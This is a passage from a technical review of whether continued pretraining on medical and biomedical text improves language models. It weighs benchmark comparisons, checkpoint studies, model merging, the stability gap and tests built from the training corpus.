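Nine of the 13 tests are MMLU subjects, which have only 11 to 33 validation questions each for selecting prompts. Choosing the best of 110 combinations on 14 anatomy questions depends heavily on luck, and the bootstrap does not capture this because it resamples only the test questions.

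### How uncertain a score on 135 questions is

The high share of ties is easier to interpret with an example. MMLU's anatomy test has 135 questions. Suppose a base model answers 81 correctly, a score of p = 0.60. If the questions are a random sample of those that examiners might have set, the standard error of the score is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.60 × 0.40/135) ≈ 0.042.

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, so it runs from about 52% to 68%.

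Now suppose the medical model answers 88 correctly, a lead of 5.2 points. Both models took the same test, so the uncertainty of the lead depends on how many questions only one of them got right. Say the medical model gained g = 20 answers and lost l = 13. The standard error of the lead is

√(g + l − (g − l)²/n)/n = √(33 − 49/135)/135 ≈ 0.042.

The lead of five points counts as a tie because its interval, −3.1 to +13.5 points, includes zero. A bootstrap would give nearly the same interval. Only one of the two models was right on 33 of the questions, and the medical model would need to be right on at least 23 of those to win, which is a lead of 9.6 points.

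At the same rate of disagreement, a lead of 1.6 points would be significant only on a test with at least about 3,700 questions. Of the 13 tests, only MedMCQA is that large. Most comparisons would end in a tie even if continued pretraining typically added one or two points, so the ties are not evidence that the medical models learned nothing, though the losses need a different explanation.

### The models trained mainly on PubMed

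Only four of the seven models trained mainly on PubMed text: the two Meditron models, BioMistral and BioMedGPT-LM, which started from the chat version of Llama 2. Clinical-Camel trained on chatbot conversations, 20,000 PubMed articles and 4,000 MedQA questions. The training data for the two OpenBioLLM models is undisclosed. Results for these other three models provide little evidence about what raw medical text adds.

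Jeong and colleagues also scored the answers in two ways. In the first, the model wrote freely, and its text had to match the correct option. An answer that repeated the whole list of options or chose two of them counted as wrong. In the second, the model could produce only an answer letter, and the most probable letter was taken as its answer. The table gives wins, ties and losses on the 13 tests for the four PubMed-trained models.

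| Model | Zero-shot, free text | Zero-shot, letters only | Three examples, free text | Three examples, letters only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meditron-70B | 0–8–5 | 4–6–3 | 0–9–4 | 2–9–2 |
| Meditron-7B | 0–9–4 | 3–10–0 | 0–3–10 | 1–12–0 |
| BioMistral-7B | 4–9–0 | 4–9–0 | 6–7–0 | 1–12–0 |
| BioMedGPT-LM-7B | 0–2–11 | 1–11–1 | 0–1–12 | 1–9–3 |
| All four | 4–28–20 | 12–36–4 | 6–20–26 | 5–42–5 |

Restricting the output to letters removed most of the losses. In the zero-shot tests, they fell from 20 to 4, with BioMedGPT-LM's falling from 11 to 1. A model that had forgotten the facts would have kept losing, so most of the losses probably came from answering in the wrong form. Meditron-70B went from no wins to four, or 30.8% of its tests. On those four tests, it gave the right letter significantly more often than Llama 2 did, but not when its output was unrestricted.

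The 12 wins against 4 losses suggest a modest gain in knowledge. But the advantage disappeared when the prompt included three solved examples, with five wins and five losses. The examples may have helped the base models more, especially plain Llama 2, which had no training in following instructions. If so, part of the zero-shot advantage would have come from understanding the task.

BioMistral is the exception, since it did not lose on any of the 13 tests in any of the four settings. Those tests include PubMedQA, so the steep drop that its developers reported there did not recur. But its wins with three examples fell from six to one when only answer letters counted, so much of that lead must have come from stating answers in the expected form.

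Why BioMistral kept up with its base model is unclear. It may have changed less during training, because its learning rate, which sets how far each step shifts the weights, peaked at a fifteenth of Meditron-7B's, and its training was much shorter. Starting from a model that could already follow instructions may also have helped, but BioMedGPT-LM started from one too and did worst of the four.

### Knowledge that a model has but does not show

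In *Adapting Large Language Models to Domains via Reading Comprehension*, Cheng, Huang and Wei (2023) looked directly for this kind of hidden knowledge. They continued pretraining LLaMA-7B, one of Meta's first-generation models, on PubMed abstracts and measured the result in three ways.

| Measure | LLaMA-7B | After training on abstracts |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted, average of five biomedical tasks | 44.2 | 41.7 |
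| Fine-tuned on the tasks | 64.2 | 66.5 |
| Knowledge probe modelled on LAMA | 36.5 | 36.9 |

They concluded that raw domain text adds knowledge but weakens a model's response to prompts. The results for Meditron and BioMedGPT-LM fit the second claim well, but the evidence for added knowledge is weaker. The probe rose by only 0.4 points, with no error margin, and better fine-tuned scores may not come from new facts. Two of the five tasks are recognising medical questions that mean the same thing and classifying the sentences of an abstract. A model could improve at both by becoming more familiar with medical prose.

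Cheng and colleagues also tried a remedy, AdaptLLM, which added exercises made from each abstract's own text, such as summarizing it or defining a term, and mixed in general instructions. This raised the prompted average to 47.3, three points above the base model, but it did not raise scores on questions from the US licensing exam. There, the base model scored 34.5, the version trained on raw abstracts 33.5 and the version with exercises 33.1. The 13-billion-parameter models showed the same pattern, with 34.7, 34.6 and 34.0. If the abstracts had taught the model exam facts that it could not express, the remedy should have raised its score. So in this experiment, the model regained its ability to respond to prompts without revealing any additional exam knowledge.

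### After fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on exam questions teaches both models what an answer should look like, which largely removes the problem of answer form. Jeong and colleagues fine-tuned every pair on the training questions for MedQA, MedMCQA and PubMedQA, keeping the original weights fixed and training a small set of added ones. The medical models won 53.8% of these comparisons and tied the rest, with an average gain of 1.6 points. The four PubMed-trained models won 11 of 16 comparisons, while the other three won 3 of 10.

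The developers reported similar results after fine-tuning. With PubMedQA excluded, Meditron-7B led its base model by 2.6 points and Meditron-70B led its own by 1.7. BioMistral led by 1.4 points across all ten tests. This agreement makes it fairly credible that PubMed text gives a small benefit, at least for these base models.

The win rate is higher partly because the tests are larger. This comparison excludes MMLU because it has only five training questions per subject, and the remaining tests have 500 to 4,183 questions, enough to detect smaller differences. Fine-tuning also makes the gain harder to interpret, because MedMCQA's training set of about 146,000 questions contains many medical facts. A medical model may learn more from these questions than its base model does, in which case the extra points would not measure what it had already learned from PubMed.

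### Hospital notes and other clinical tasks

If training on PubMed text mainly helps with material that resembles it, it should help less with hospital notes. Jeong and colleagues tested all ten medical models on eight tasks based on such notes. The tasks included expanding abbreviations, deciding whether a patient had asthma or diabetes, and judging whether one statement followed from another.

| Setting | Medical model wins | Tie | Medical model loses |
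|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 28.0% | 36.0% | 36.0% |
| Three solved examples | 26.7% | 16.7% | 56.7% |
| After fine-tuning | 6.7% | 90.7% | 2.7% |

Clinical-Camel and the first version of Med42, both trained largely on questions and conversations, had 13 of the 21 zero-shot wins. Their base model, Llama-2-70B, had no such training, so these wins may again reflect a better grasp of the task. The PubMed-trained models won 2 of 27 zero-shot comparisons and lost 19. After fine-tuning, they won none of the 27 and lost one.

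The contrast with their 11 wins out of 16 on exam questions fits the idea that the gain depends on how similar the training text is to the test, but there are other possible explanations. The notes supply most of the information needed, so these tasks require less recall. All the models also scored highly after fine-tuning, which left little room for a difference.

Two other comparisons also found that medical models did worse on clinical work. In *Does Biomedical Training Lead to Better Medical Performance?*, Dada, Koraş and colleagues (2025) compared 12 biomedical models with their base models on six clinical tasks and found that 11 scored lower. They point out that earlier favourable results came mainly from multiple-choice tests.

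*Biomedical Large Languages Models Seem Not to Be Superior to Generalist Models* (Dorfner, Dada and colleagues, 2024) tested models on recent case questions they were unlikely to have seen in training, taken from *JAMA* and the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM). The table gives accuracy in percent, with 95% intervals.

| Model | JAMA (140 questions) | NEJM (347 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 65.0 (57–73) | 74.6 (70–79) |
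| OpenBioLLM-70B | 66.4 (59–74) | 74.1 (70–78) |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 52.1 (44–60) | 46.4 (41–52) |
| BioMistral-7B | 27.9 (21–35) | 37.2 (32–42) |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 44.3 (36–53) | 26.8 (22–32) |
| Meditron-7B | 12.9 (7–18) | 4.9 (3–7) |

Dorfner and colleagues measured BioMistral's apparently severe deficit against version 0.2 of Mistral Instruct, but BioMistral was trained from version 0.1. They likewise compared Meditron-7B with the chat version of Llama 2, although it was trained from the base version. Meditron-7B scored 4.9% on the NEJM cases, far below the 20% expected from random guessing among five options, so the score cannot be a measure of medical knowledge. The model gave no comprehensible answers until the researchers rearranged the prompt.

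Dorfner and colleagues suggest that continued pretraining may do more harm than fine-tuning on examples alone, though they say they cannot settle this with their data. OpenBioLLM-8B, which they class as a fine-tuned model, is a clear counterexample. It scored 17.9% on the JAMA cases, while Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 57.1%, a larger gap than BioMistral's or Meditron-7B's.

### What the base models may already have read

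Comparing a released model with its base model cannot show whether the domain corpus contained anything new. The makers of general models disclose little about their training text, but Jeong and colleagues name both the Pile and the research collection S2ORC as common sources that include PubMed data. Meditron's papers came from S2ORC, and Cheng and colleagues took their abstracts from the Pile. If Llama 2 had already trained on many of the same articles, Meditron's further training mostly repeated facts the model had already seen. A small gain would then be unsurprising, and it would be weak evidence about the effect of training on facts that a model has never seen.

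None of these teams counted how many exam answers appear in the PubMed text, so fact coverage is also unknown. Exams mostly test textbook knowledge, which research papers tend to assume their readers already have while reporting new findings. A model could therefore learn a great deal from PubMed that none of these tests would detect.

The comparisons also don't isolate training length. Meditron was trained on about ten times as many tokens as BioMistral and did worse relative to its base model, but the two also differ in base model, learning rate and choice of text. However, Hernández Cano and colleagues tested Meditron-70B at several points during its training.

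## What longer training adds: runs tested at several checkpoints

Testing a single training run at several checkpoints (saved copies of the model) avoids most of the problems of comparing released models, because little changes between checkpoints except the number of tokens the model has trained on. In the most detailed study of this kind, *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (November 2026), Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues trained eight general models on German medical text and tested each at 18 checkpoints.

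### Eight models, one pass through the text

All eight models come from Qwen, Alibaba's family of general models, and had already been trained to follow instructions. Four are from the Qwen2.5 generation, with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights, and four are from Qwen3, with 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion. The domain corpus is 7.3 million German web documents (9.5 billion tokens) that a classifier selected from FineWeb2, a public web collection. Each model trained on it once. The checkpoints are spaced logarithmically, close together early in the run and far apart late in it.

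To restore the ability to follow instructions, which training on raw text tends to weaken, Doll and colleagues merged every checkpoint with the model it had started from, using a method called spherical linear interpolation (SLERP). If a is a set of weights in the original model, b the same set after training, θ the angle between them and t a number from 0 to 1, then

merged weights = [sin((1 − t)θ) · a + sin(tθ) · b] / sin θ.

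This gives the original model at t = 0 and the trained one at t = 1. The value of t varied by layer and averaged about 0.5, so the tested models were roughly midway between the two.

The first measure was multiple-choice accuracy on German versions of MedQA and three MMLU subjects (anatomy, clinical knowledge and college medicine). The second was the quality of free-text answers to 216 medical requests. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini compared each answer with the original model's answer, and a statistical model converted the wins, losses and ties into a score, where 0.5 means the two models performed equally well.

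Accuracy rose mostly within the first 4 billion tokens and then levelled off. Judged quality typically levelled off after 2 to 3 billion tokens, at 0.61 to 0.70 for the Qwen2.5 models and 0.53 to 0.64 for the Qwen3 models. Two models ended up slightly worse than they began, Qwen2.5 0.5B in accuracy and Qwen3 8B in judged quality. Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 0.6B had the largest relative gains in accuracy, so model size predicted gains poorly.

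Model size did predict absolute accuracy, however. After medical training, the two smaller Qwen3 models were each about 85% as accurate as the next larger model without that training, and the two larger ones were somewhat over 92% as accurate. A user who could run the next larger model would have gained more exam accuracy by switching to it than by training the smaller one on 9.5 billion tokens.

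### The saturating curve and c90

To compare how quickly the two measures levelled off, Doll and colleagues fitted a curve to each model's results. With x for the number of tokens in billions, the curve is

y(x) = y₀ + (A − y₀)(1 − e^(−x/τ)),

where y₀ is the starting level, A the level at which the curve flattens out, and τ sets the pace. The measure c90 is the number of tokens at which the model has made 90% of its total gain, A − y₀. Setting 1 − e^(−x/τ) to 0.9 gives c90 = τ ln 10, or about 2.3τ. With a c90 of 3.5 billion tokens, for example, τ is 1.52 billion. Such a model makes 48% of its gain in the first billion tokens, 90% by 3.5 billion and 99% by 7 billion.

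They applied the same curve to a third measure, which needs no judge. It tracks how far the model's wording has moved by comparing token frequencies in a checkpoint's answers with those in the original model's, on a scale from 0 (identical frequencies) to 1 (no tokens in common).

| Measure | Median c90 (billion tokens) | Models with a usable curve |
|---|---|---|
| Judged answer quality | 1.7 | 8 of 8 |
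| Change in wording | 1.9 | 5 of 8 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 3.5 | 6 of 8 |

A curve was usable if it accounted for at least 60% of the variation between checkpoints. The accuracy curves for Qwen2.5 0.5B and Qwen3 1.7B were ruled out because they accounted for only 4% and 17%. Both models' accuracy changed little compared with the noise. The median of 3.5 billion tokens therefore describes only the models whose accuracy clearly changed and then settled.

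The estimates for individual models are imprecise. For Qwen3 0.6B, c90 for accuracy is 6.3 billion tokens, with a 95% interval from 3.8 to 13.7 billion, which extends well past the end of the run. For Qwen3 8B, it is 2.6 billion, with an interval from 1.6 to 4.5 billion. Judged quality settled before accuracy in five of the six models with both curves (p = 0.06 for the difference). With six models, the test cannot give a p-value below about 0.03 even if all six agree, so 0.06 is about as strong a result as it can give when one disagrees. Doll and colleagues call the earlier settling of quality a consistent tendency, which seems right.

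The plateau may also be partly due to the training schedule. The learning rate followed a cosine curve, rising briefly and then falling for the rest of the run. If it fell to zero, as is usual, it was below an eighth of its peak for the last fifth of the tokens. The model could have stopped improving because its weights were barely changing, even if it had more to learn from the text. A run planned from the start for 20 billion tokens might plateau later than this one.

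### Sounding medical before knowing more

The difference between 1.7 and 3.5 billion tokens matters because the judge's ratings level off before accuracy does. After 1.7 billion tokens, the judge already rates a model's answers nearly as highly as it ever will, but on a curve with the median c90 for accuracy, the model has made about two thirds of its gain in accuracy.

Doll and colleagues also had GPT-5-mini rate the answers for helpfulness, clarity, engagement and factuality. The first three ratings levelled off early, while factuality kept rising until the end of training, most visibly in the 3B and 7B Qwen2.5 models. GPT-5-mini was the only judge, and its medical knowledge limits what it can check, but its factuality ratings tracked the exam scores, which don't depend on it.

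HealthBench, a set of health conversations with grading criteria written by physicians, provides further support. On 180 of these conversations, only Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 0.6B, the two models with the clearest gains in accuracy, finished above their original models. Qwen2.5 7B rose from about 0.155 to 0.18, where the maximum is 1. The three larger Qwen3 models finished below their starting scores. Two of those three had improved in the head-to-head comparisons, so a judge's preference can rise while the medical content gets slightly worse by physicians' criteria. The small declines may be noise, since there were only 180 conversations and most were machine-translated, but the results show no sign of a general gain.

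### How much of the gain is medical

The models were trained on German medical text, but the original training data for the Qwen models contained far more text in other languages than in German. A model might answer a question correctly in English but get it wrong in German. Some of the early rise could therefore come from better German rather than from new medical facts.

An earlier paper on the same corpus, *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap* (Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues, 2026), allows a rough estimate. The researchers trained three models on the corpus for two epochs. As a control, they trained one of the three for the same length on random pages from the German part of FineWeb2, of which their classifier counted only 0.89% as medical. The table gives average accuracy on the same four tests, in percent.

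| Model and training text | Before | After training | After merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, medical | 49.7 | 56.3 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, medical | 59.1 | 64.9 | 65.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, random German | 59.1 | 61.7 | 62.9 |
| Mistral-Small-24B, medical | 71.9 | 73.5 | 74.9 |

Qwen2.5-7B gained 5.8 points on average after training on medical text and 2.6 points after training on random German text. These averages understate the effect of the random text because they give the 135 anatomy questions the same weight as the 500 from MedQA. Across all 1,073 questions, the scores convert to 616 correct answers before training, 649 after random German text and 668 after medical text. The random text accounts for 33 of the 52 additional correct answers, or 44 of 58 after merging. On MedQA, the hardest of the four tests, the model scored slightly higher after training on random text than on medical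 text (53.2% against 52.6%).

A lead of 19 questions on a test of about a thousand could easily be due to chance, though Doll and colleagues regard it as a significant effect of domain text. The medical pages probably did add something, as they helped a good deal in anatomy. But when a model trains for longer on German medical pages, part of the improvement comes from the extra practice in German.

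This limits what the November curves show about medical facts. Without a control run tested at the same 18 checkpoints, the rise over the first 4 billion tokens could come mainly from better language skills, with the model learning medical facts at a different pace. The translations also add noise. Professional translators produced the German MMLU questions, but software translated MedQA, and longer training can't fix a question that the software garbled. The earlier paper doesn't show what a second pass adds either, because it reports results only from the end of each run.

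### What merging does to the scores

Merging also makes the curves harder to interpret, because every result in the November study's main analysis comes from a merged model. The appendix gives scores before and after merging on general tests, including GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, again in German. Training on medical text lowered the GSM8K scores of seven of the eight models. Qwen3 4B, for instance, fell from 71.2% to 57.9%, and merging raised its score to 72.2%.

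Six of the eight merged models scored higher than both of the models they combined, though three of the six did so by only about a point. Qwen3 1.7B scored 34.7% before training, 32.3% after training and 47.5% after merging. The models are unlikely to have learned arithmetic from medical web pages, so merging itself must be able to raise a test score, perhaps by restoring the answer format while keeping the improved German. *A Modular Approach for Clinical SLMs Driven by Synthetic Data* (2025) likewise found that merging a trained model back into its base model systematically raised accuracy on questions about medical codes.

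Merging had a much smaller effect on the medical exams. In the earlier paper, it added 0.4 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.1 for Mistral-7B, so it can hardly have created their gains. A more serious concern is that merging hides losses. Because half of the merged model comes from the original, it will show a weaker version of any effect of training, including any damage at the start.

### An early drop in performance

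Such damage appears in a run without merging. In *Efficient Domain Continual pretraining by Mitigating the Stability Gap*, Guo, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained OpenLlama-3B, an open general model, on 50 billion tokens and tested it every 5 billion. To build their domain corpus, they trained a simple word-prediction model on medical Wikipedia articles and kept the passages from RefinedWeb, another web collection, to which it gave the lowest perplexity.

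Average accuracy on four medical tests fell during the first 5 billion tokens, then recovered and eventually passed its starting point. The fall was statistically significant over five repetitions of the run. TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, followed the same pattern, as did a model trained on legal text. Meanwhile, the perplexity of medical Wikipedia articles fell steadily from the beginning, so anyone watching only perplexity would have seen progress even while the test scores got worse. Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2026), in *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?*, criticise the field for using training loss as a stand-in for knowledge in this way.

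Guo and colleagues explain the drop with the stability gap, a term from research on image classifiers, which often get worse at old tasks when they begin a new one and then recover. The idea is that each update of the weights, G, combines two pulls:

G = α · G(plasticity) + (1 − α) · G(stability).

The plasticity part moves the weights towards the new text, and the stability part preserves what the model could already do. The plasticity part dominates early on because the new text is unfamiliar. As general abilities decline, the loss on ordinary language within the medical text rises, which strengthens the stability part until those abilities recover.

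Two observations fit this account. Scores on common-sense questions followed the same V shape. Early in training, the network's lower layers also changed over 1.35 times as much, relative to their size, as its upper layers, which earlier research links to task skills. Neither observation separates the effects of the two pulls, so the formula is still more of an illustration than a measurement.

The starting scores also suggest that the drop had little to do with medical facts. On three of the four tests in the main comparison, OpenLlama-3B began at 25.4% to 25.6%, about the level of guessing, so those scores had little room to fall. The fall in the average probably came mostly from PubMedQA, the reading test, where the model began at 68.4%. The temporary loss was more likely in the model's ability to read and respond than in its knowledge of medicine.

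This timing conflicts with the German results, where most of the accuracy gain came in the first 4 billion tokens. Merging is one likely reason, because it restores the abilities that the stability gap is supposed to disrupt. The Qwen models had also already been instruction-tuned, and better German may have outweighed any early loss. The peak learning rates were close (2e-5 and 3e-5), so they probably don't explain the difference.

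### More passes over less text

Guo and colleagues concluded that a long single pass wastes computation, because a constant supply of new text keeps the model in its unstable phase. They instead tried training on 5 billion tokens per epoch. About 82% of the tokens came from medical passages with the lowest perplexity, redrawn for each epoch from a pool of 5 billion tokens. The rest resembled the other sources in a general model's training text. The table compares the result with the single long pass, in percent.

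| Training | MMLU, medical | PubMedQA | MedMCQA | MedQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.6 | 68.4 | 25.4 | 25.4 | 36.2 |
| 50 billion tokens, one pass | 26.1 | 70.4 | 26.1 | 27.1 | 37.4 |
| 20 billion tokens, new recipe | 30.0 | 71.2 | 34.0 | 27.8 | 40.7 |

Even after 50 billion tokens, the single pass left scores on the three recall tests within about two points of guessing. One reason may be that OpenLlama-3B's original training text included RefinedWeb, so the model had already been trained on much of the supposedly new text. The recipe did better with less than half the computation, but a model that knew only about 12% of the answers and guessed the rest would also be expected to score its 34.0% on MedMCQA.

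The recipe changes the selection, the repetition and the mixture at once, so its overall score is weak evidence about the effect of repetition alone. An earlier version of the paper, *Efficient Continual Pre-training by Mitigating the Stability Gap* (Guo, Fu and colleagues, 2024), tests repetition more directly with a run in which the model made five passes over 5 billion randomly chosen medical tokens. The model recovered faster than in the single long pass, and its performance peaked in the fourth of the five passes.

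The size of the repeated set also mattered, with 5 billion tokens giving the highest peak performance. With 1 billion carefully selected tokens, the model did well at first but got worse in later epochs. Guo and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, where a model fits its training text so closely that it does worse on anything else. With 10 billion tokens, performance again dropped early and took longer to recover.

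The recipe worked less well on a stronger model. After four epochs, Llama-3-8B scored slightly lower on the medical tests than it had before continued pretraining, although its perplexity on medical text had fallen considerably. Guo and colleagues suspect that they could not match the model's original training text closely enough, because Meta has not disclosed the mixture.

They then fine-tuned several versions of Llama-3-8B on exam questions. The average score was 69.8% without any continued pretraining, 70.8% after 50 billion medical tokens and 76.7% after the recipe. Nearly all of the last gain came from MedMCQA, which rose from 60.0% to 81.4%, while MedQA rose only from 61.1% to 61.5%. General medical knowledge should have helped on both exams, so the MedMCQA gain looks more like an effect of something specific to that exam, possibly overlap between its questions and the training data.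 It would be unwise to credit the gain to repeated passes.

### Does a larger model gain more from the same training?

In the earlier German paper, the two models with 7 billion weights gained about 6 points from training, and the one with 24 billion gained 1.6. The merged 24B model did worse than its base model in a head-to-head comparison of free-text answers. A model that has already learned more has less left to learn from the same pages, as Malaquias Junior, Pires and colleagues also expected in *The Interplay between Domain Specialization and Model Size* (2025).

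Doll and colleagues describe a study that continued the pretraining of Qwen2.5 base models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on Portuguese legal, medical and accounting text. For the same amount of computation, the specialised models had lower perplexity on multiple-choice questions than their general counterparts at every size, and the advantage grew with model size. However, perplexity can fall without any answer changing from wrong to right.

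In the November study, the largest Qwen2.5 model (7B) gained more in judged quality than the smallest (0.5B) from the same number of tokens, but less per unit of computation. The gain per unit was 63 for the 0.5B model and 5 for the 7B model, which took about 20 times as much computation to train on the same text. Multiplying the gain per unit by the computation used gives total gains of about 13 points for the 0.5B model and 20 for the 7B model.

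In the November study, the number of training tokens before gains leveled off varied considerably between models, with no clear trend with model size. The size of the gain seems to depend more on what the base model had already learned and on the language of the test than on the number of weights.

### Raw text compared with instructions

The effort spent on longer training with raw text could instead go to other methods, especially instruction tuning, in which a model trains on requests paired with good answers. In *Beyond Fine-tuning*, Christophe, Raha and colleagues (2024) adapted two Mistral models to clinical work with a 50-billion-token corpus and 500 million tokens of instruction data. They report that continued pretraining beyond 250 billion tokens brought only marginal improvements and that instruction tuning had more influence. If those tokens all came from that corpus, 250 billion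 is five passes through it, close to the point where repetition stopped helping OpenLlama-3B.

In 2026 several teams compared models given continued pretraining, supervised fine-tuning, or both. In the largest comparison, *Trade-offs in Medical LLM Adaptation* (2026), Belmadani, El Khettari and colleagues tested models on French medical questions. They used three model families in several sizes, and three kinds of starting model, to separate the effect of training from that of the base model. On multiple-choice questions, the combination most often scored best, but its lead over fine-tuning alone was small and frequently not statistically significant, so they recommend fine-tuning alone as the default. In an earlier French comparison, *Medical Knowledge Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2025), the combination also scored best, and fine-tuning alone did well with less computation.

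On free-text answers, by contrast, continued pretraining consistently raised the scores that count how many words an answer shares with a reference answer, while fine-tuning often made the answers worse. These scores can rise because an answer uses the right vocabulary as well as because its content is right, so the result is weak evidence that the model learned more facts. It fits the German finding that raw text quickly changes a model's wording.

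Italian results are less favourable to continued pretraining. In *Small LLMs for Medical NLP* (2026), models given both continued pretraining and fine-tuning generally did worse than models given only fine-tuning, although the combination worked well for the smallest model, Gemma-3-1B. It averaged 59.4 across the tasks, 4.7 points more than the much larger Qwen3-32B with four solved examples in the prompt. Most of the tasks involve extracting information from a text, so they depend less on recall than exam questions do.

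The Italian training may also have been too short. *Thesis Proposal* (Ferrazzi, Lavelli and Magnini, 2026) puts the Italian corpus at 405 million words, probably less than a billion tokens. If accuracy followed a curve like the median one for the German models, a single pass through that corpus would yield less than half of the eventual gain.

For a model with about a billion weights, Ferrazzi and colleagues calculate that continued pretraining on 2.4 billion words takes roughly 600 times as much computation as instruction tuning on 4 million. Longer training would make the difference larger. Because the advantage from continued pretraining is often too small to measure, it doesn't justify the extra computation, at least when the goal is a higher exam score.

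### Length when the text stays the same

The German models in the November study made a single pass over their corpus, so each later checkpoint had also trained on new pages, which could have covered more of the tested facts. Yet exam accuracy hardly changed after 4 billion tokens, when more than half of the corpus was still to come. Either the later pages seldom stated tested facts that were missing from the earlier ones, or the models no longer learned those facts, which the falling learning rate would make more likely.

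The five passes over a random set of 5 billion tokens come closest to holding the text fixed. Additional passes helped until the fourth, but the model was barely better than guessing on most of the tests. Together with the German runs, this suggests that more training on the same text can raise exam accuracy by a few points, mostly in the first few billion tokens or the first few epochs. There is no record for any of these runs of which questions the text answered, or how often, so it is unclear whether accuracy stopped rising because the models had learned what the corpus could teach them about the tests.

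## Tests drawn from the training text itself

A public exam can miss most of what a model learns from a domain corpus, because the corpus may contain few of the facts tested. Suppose the corpus contains 10% of the facts on a four-option exam, the base model has already learned half of these, and training teaches it 40% of the other half. The model then learns 2% of the tested facts from the corpus, but its score rises by only 1.5 points because guessing would already have gotten a quarter of those questions right. Medical models often gain about that much on public exams, yet such a model might have learned 40% of all the unfamiliar facts in its corpus. Researchers can measure this by writing questions from the corpus itself, which brings fact coverage close to 100%.

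### From abstract to exam question

In *Tracing Multilingual Knowledge Acquisition Dynamics in Domain Adaptation*, Zhao, Yoshinaga and colleagues (2026) used a procedure called AdaXEval to turn sentences from their domain training corpus into multiple-choice questions. The corpus consisted of biomedical abstracts in Japanese and English from J-STAGE, a Japanese platform for research journals.

The procedure starts with 10,000 abstracts that exist in both languages. Software splits them into sentences and keeps those that name at least two biomedical entities, such as a gene and a disease. Three open language models then classify whether each sentence states a fact and write the fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. Each model's confidence score lies between 0 and 1, and the procedure keeps a sentence if its three scores add up to more than 2.

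For each remaining fact, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 writes a cloze item close to the original sentence, such as "Blood sugar level can be controlled by ____". It then rewords the item as a question with different vocabulary ("Which substance helps manage glycemic levels in the body?") and adds three wrong options on the same topic. Finally, a language model discards faulty items.

| Stage | English | Japanese |
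|---|---|---|
| Sentences in the 10,000 abstracts | 81,770 | 71,661 |
| Sentences naming two or more entities | 45,390 | 40,762 |
| Facts extracted | 4,840 | 3,926 |
| Items left after the final check | 3,236 | 2,553 |

The test uses only about 4% of the sentences, those that language models rate as most plainly factual. These sentences may also be the easiest to learn from.

The model never writes an answer. Instead, Zhao and colleagues compute the loss for each option in turn. For a cloze item, this is

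L = −(1/n) Σ log P(sₜ | the words before the blank, s₁, …, sₜ₋₁),

where s₁ to sₙ are the tokens of the option and of whatever follows the blank. For a paraphrased question, only the option's tokens count. The option with the lowest loss is the model's answer, and random guessing would score 25%.

The first author checked 50 items per language, with help from chatbots on medical points, and rated most of them highly. The wrong options were the weakest part. In English, their plausibility averaged 2.16 out of 3, where 2 means that basic knowledge of the field is enough to rule an option out. Some items also test memory of a passage more than knowledge of medicine. For example, the question "Which clinical signs are most frequently observed?" doesn't name a disease, and its answer, fever with an enlarged liver and spleen, is right only for the patients in the source abstract.

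### Four epochs on half a billion tokens

The base model was llm-jp-3-13B, a Japanese-English model with 13 billion weights. Zhao and colleagues continued its pretraining once on English and once on Japanese, each time for four epochs on 0.5 billion tokens. The table gives accuracy in percent, with accuracy corrected for guessing in the last column.

| Language | Items | Before | After | Share known, before and after |
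|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Cloze | 36.1 | 59.6 | 15 → 46 |
| English | Paraphrase | 32.6 | 54.7 | 10 → 40 |
| Japanese | Cloze | 45.7 | 75.9 | 28 → 68 |
| Japanese | Paraphrase | 34.9 | 53.8 | 13 → 38 |

With more than 2,500 questions per language, chance could move each score by about two points, so it does not explain the gains of 19 to 30 points. These gains are more than ten times the typical gain on a public exam. In English, scores on paraphrases improved almost as much as scores on cloze items, so most of what the model learned did not depend on the original wording. In Japanese, the gain on paraphrases was 11 points smaller than the gain on cloze items. The model forgot little in the language it was trained on. On the English cloze items, 27.1% of the answers changed from wrong to right and 3.7% from right to wrong.

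Hardly any of this carried over to the other language. Training on English raised accuracy on the Japanese questions by 3.6 points, and training on Japanese raised accuracy on the English ones by 3.1. After English training, 12.7% of the Japanese answers changed from wrong to right and 9.2% from right to wrong. In a separate one-epoch run, only 5.5% changed from right to wrong and the net gain was 5.0 points, so longer training may have done harm here. Two smaller models, with 3.7 and 7.2 billion weights, showed the same overall pattern at lower accuracy.

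### Loss shielding

The loss on the correct answers did not fall steadily as accuracy rose. On the cloze items, it fell early in training and then increased, while accuracy kept improving until about step 10,000 (in the third epoch, going by the stated batch size). Zhao and colleagues explain this with what they call loss shielding. As the model overfits to the exact wording of its training text, its loss rises on almost everything worded differently, but it rises more slowly for correct answers than for wrong ones. Here is an invented example:

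| Option | Loss before | Loss after |
|---|---|---|
| Insulin (correct) | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| Glucagon | 3.1 | 4.4 |
| Cortisol | 3.3 | 4.6 |
| Thyroxine | 3.4 | 4.7 |

Before training, glucagon has the lowest loss, so the model gets the question wrong. After training, it picks the correct answer, insulin, even though insulin's loss has risen. Zhao and colleagues track this change by dividing the correct answer's loss by the sum of all four answers' losses. In the example, this share falls from 3.2/13.0 = 0.25 to 3.8/17.5 = 0.22. In their runs, the share closely mirrored accuracy.

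When accuracy rises, the correct answer's share of the four losses will nearly always fall, because the same losses determine which option the model picks. The fall is therefore less informative than it may seem. Loss shielding describes what happened well but explains it only partly, since it doesn't explain why the correct answers' losses rise more slowly. A natural guess is that the model has learned the facts.

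The example also shows a weakness of the scoring method. The model's average probability for each token of "insulin" fell from about 4% to 2%, so it became less likely to write the correct answer when asked the question directly. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their scores do not fully capture what a model would write.

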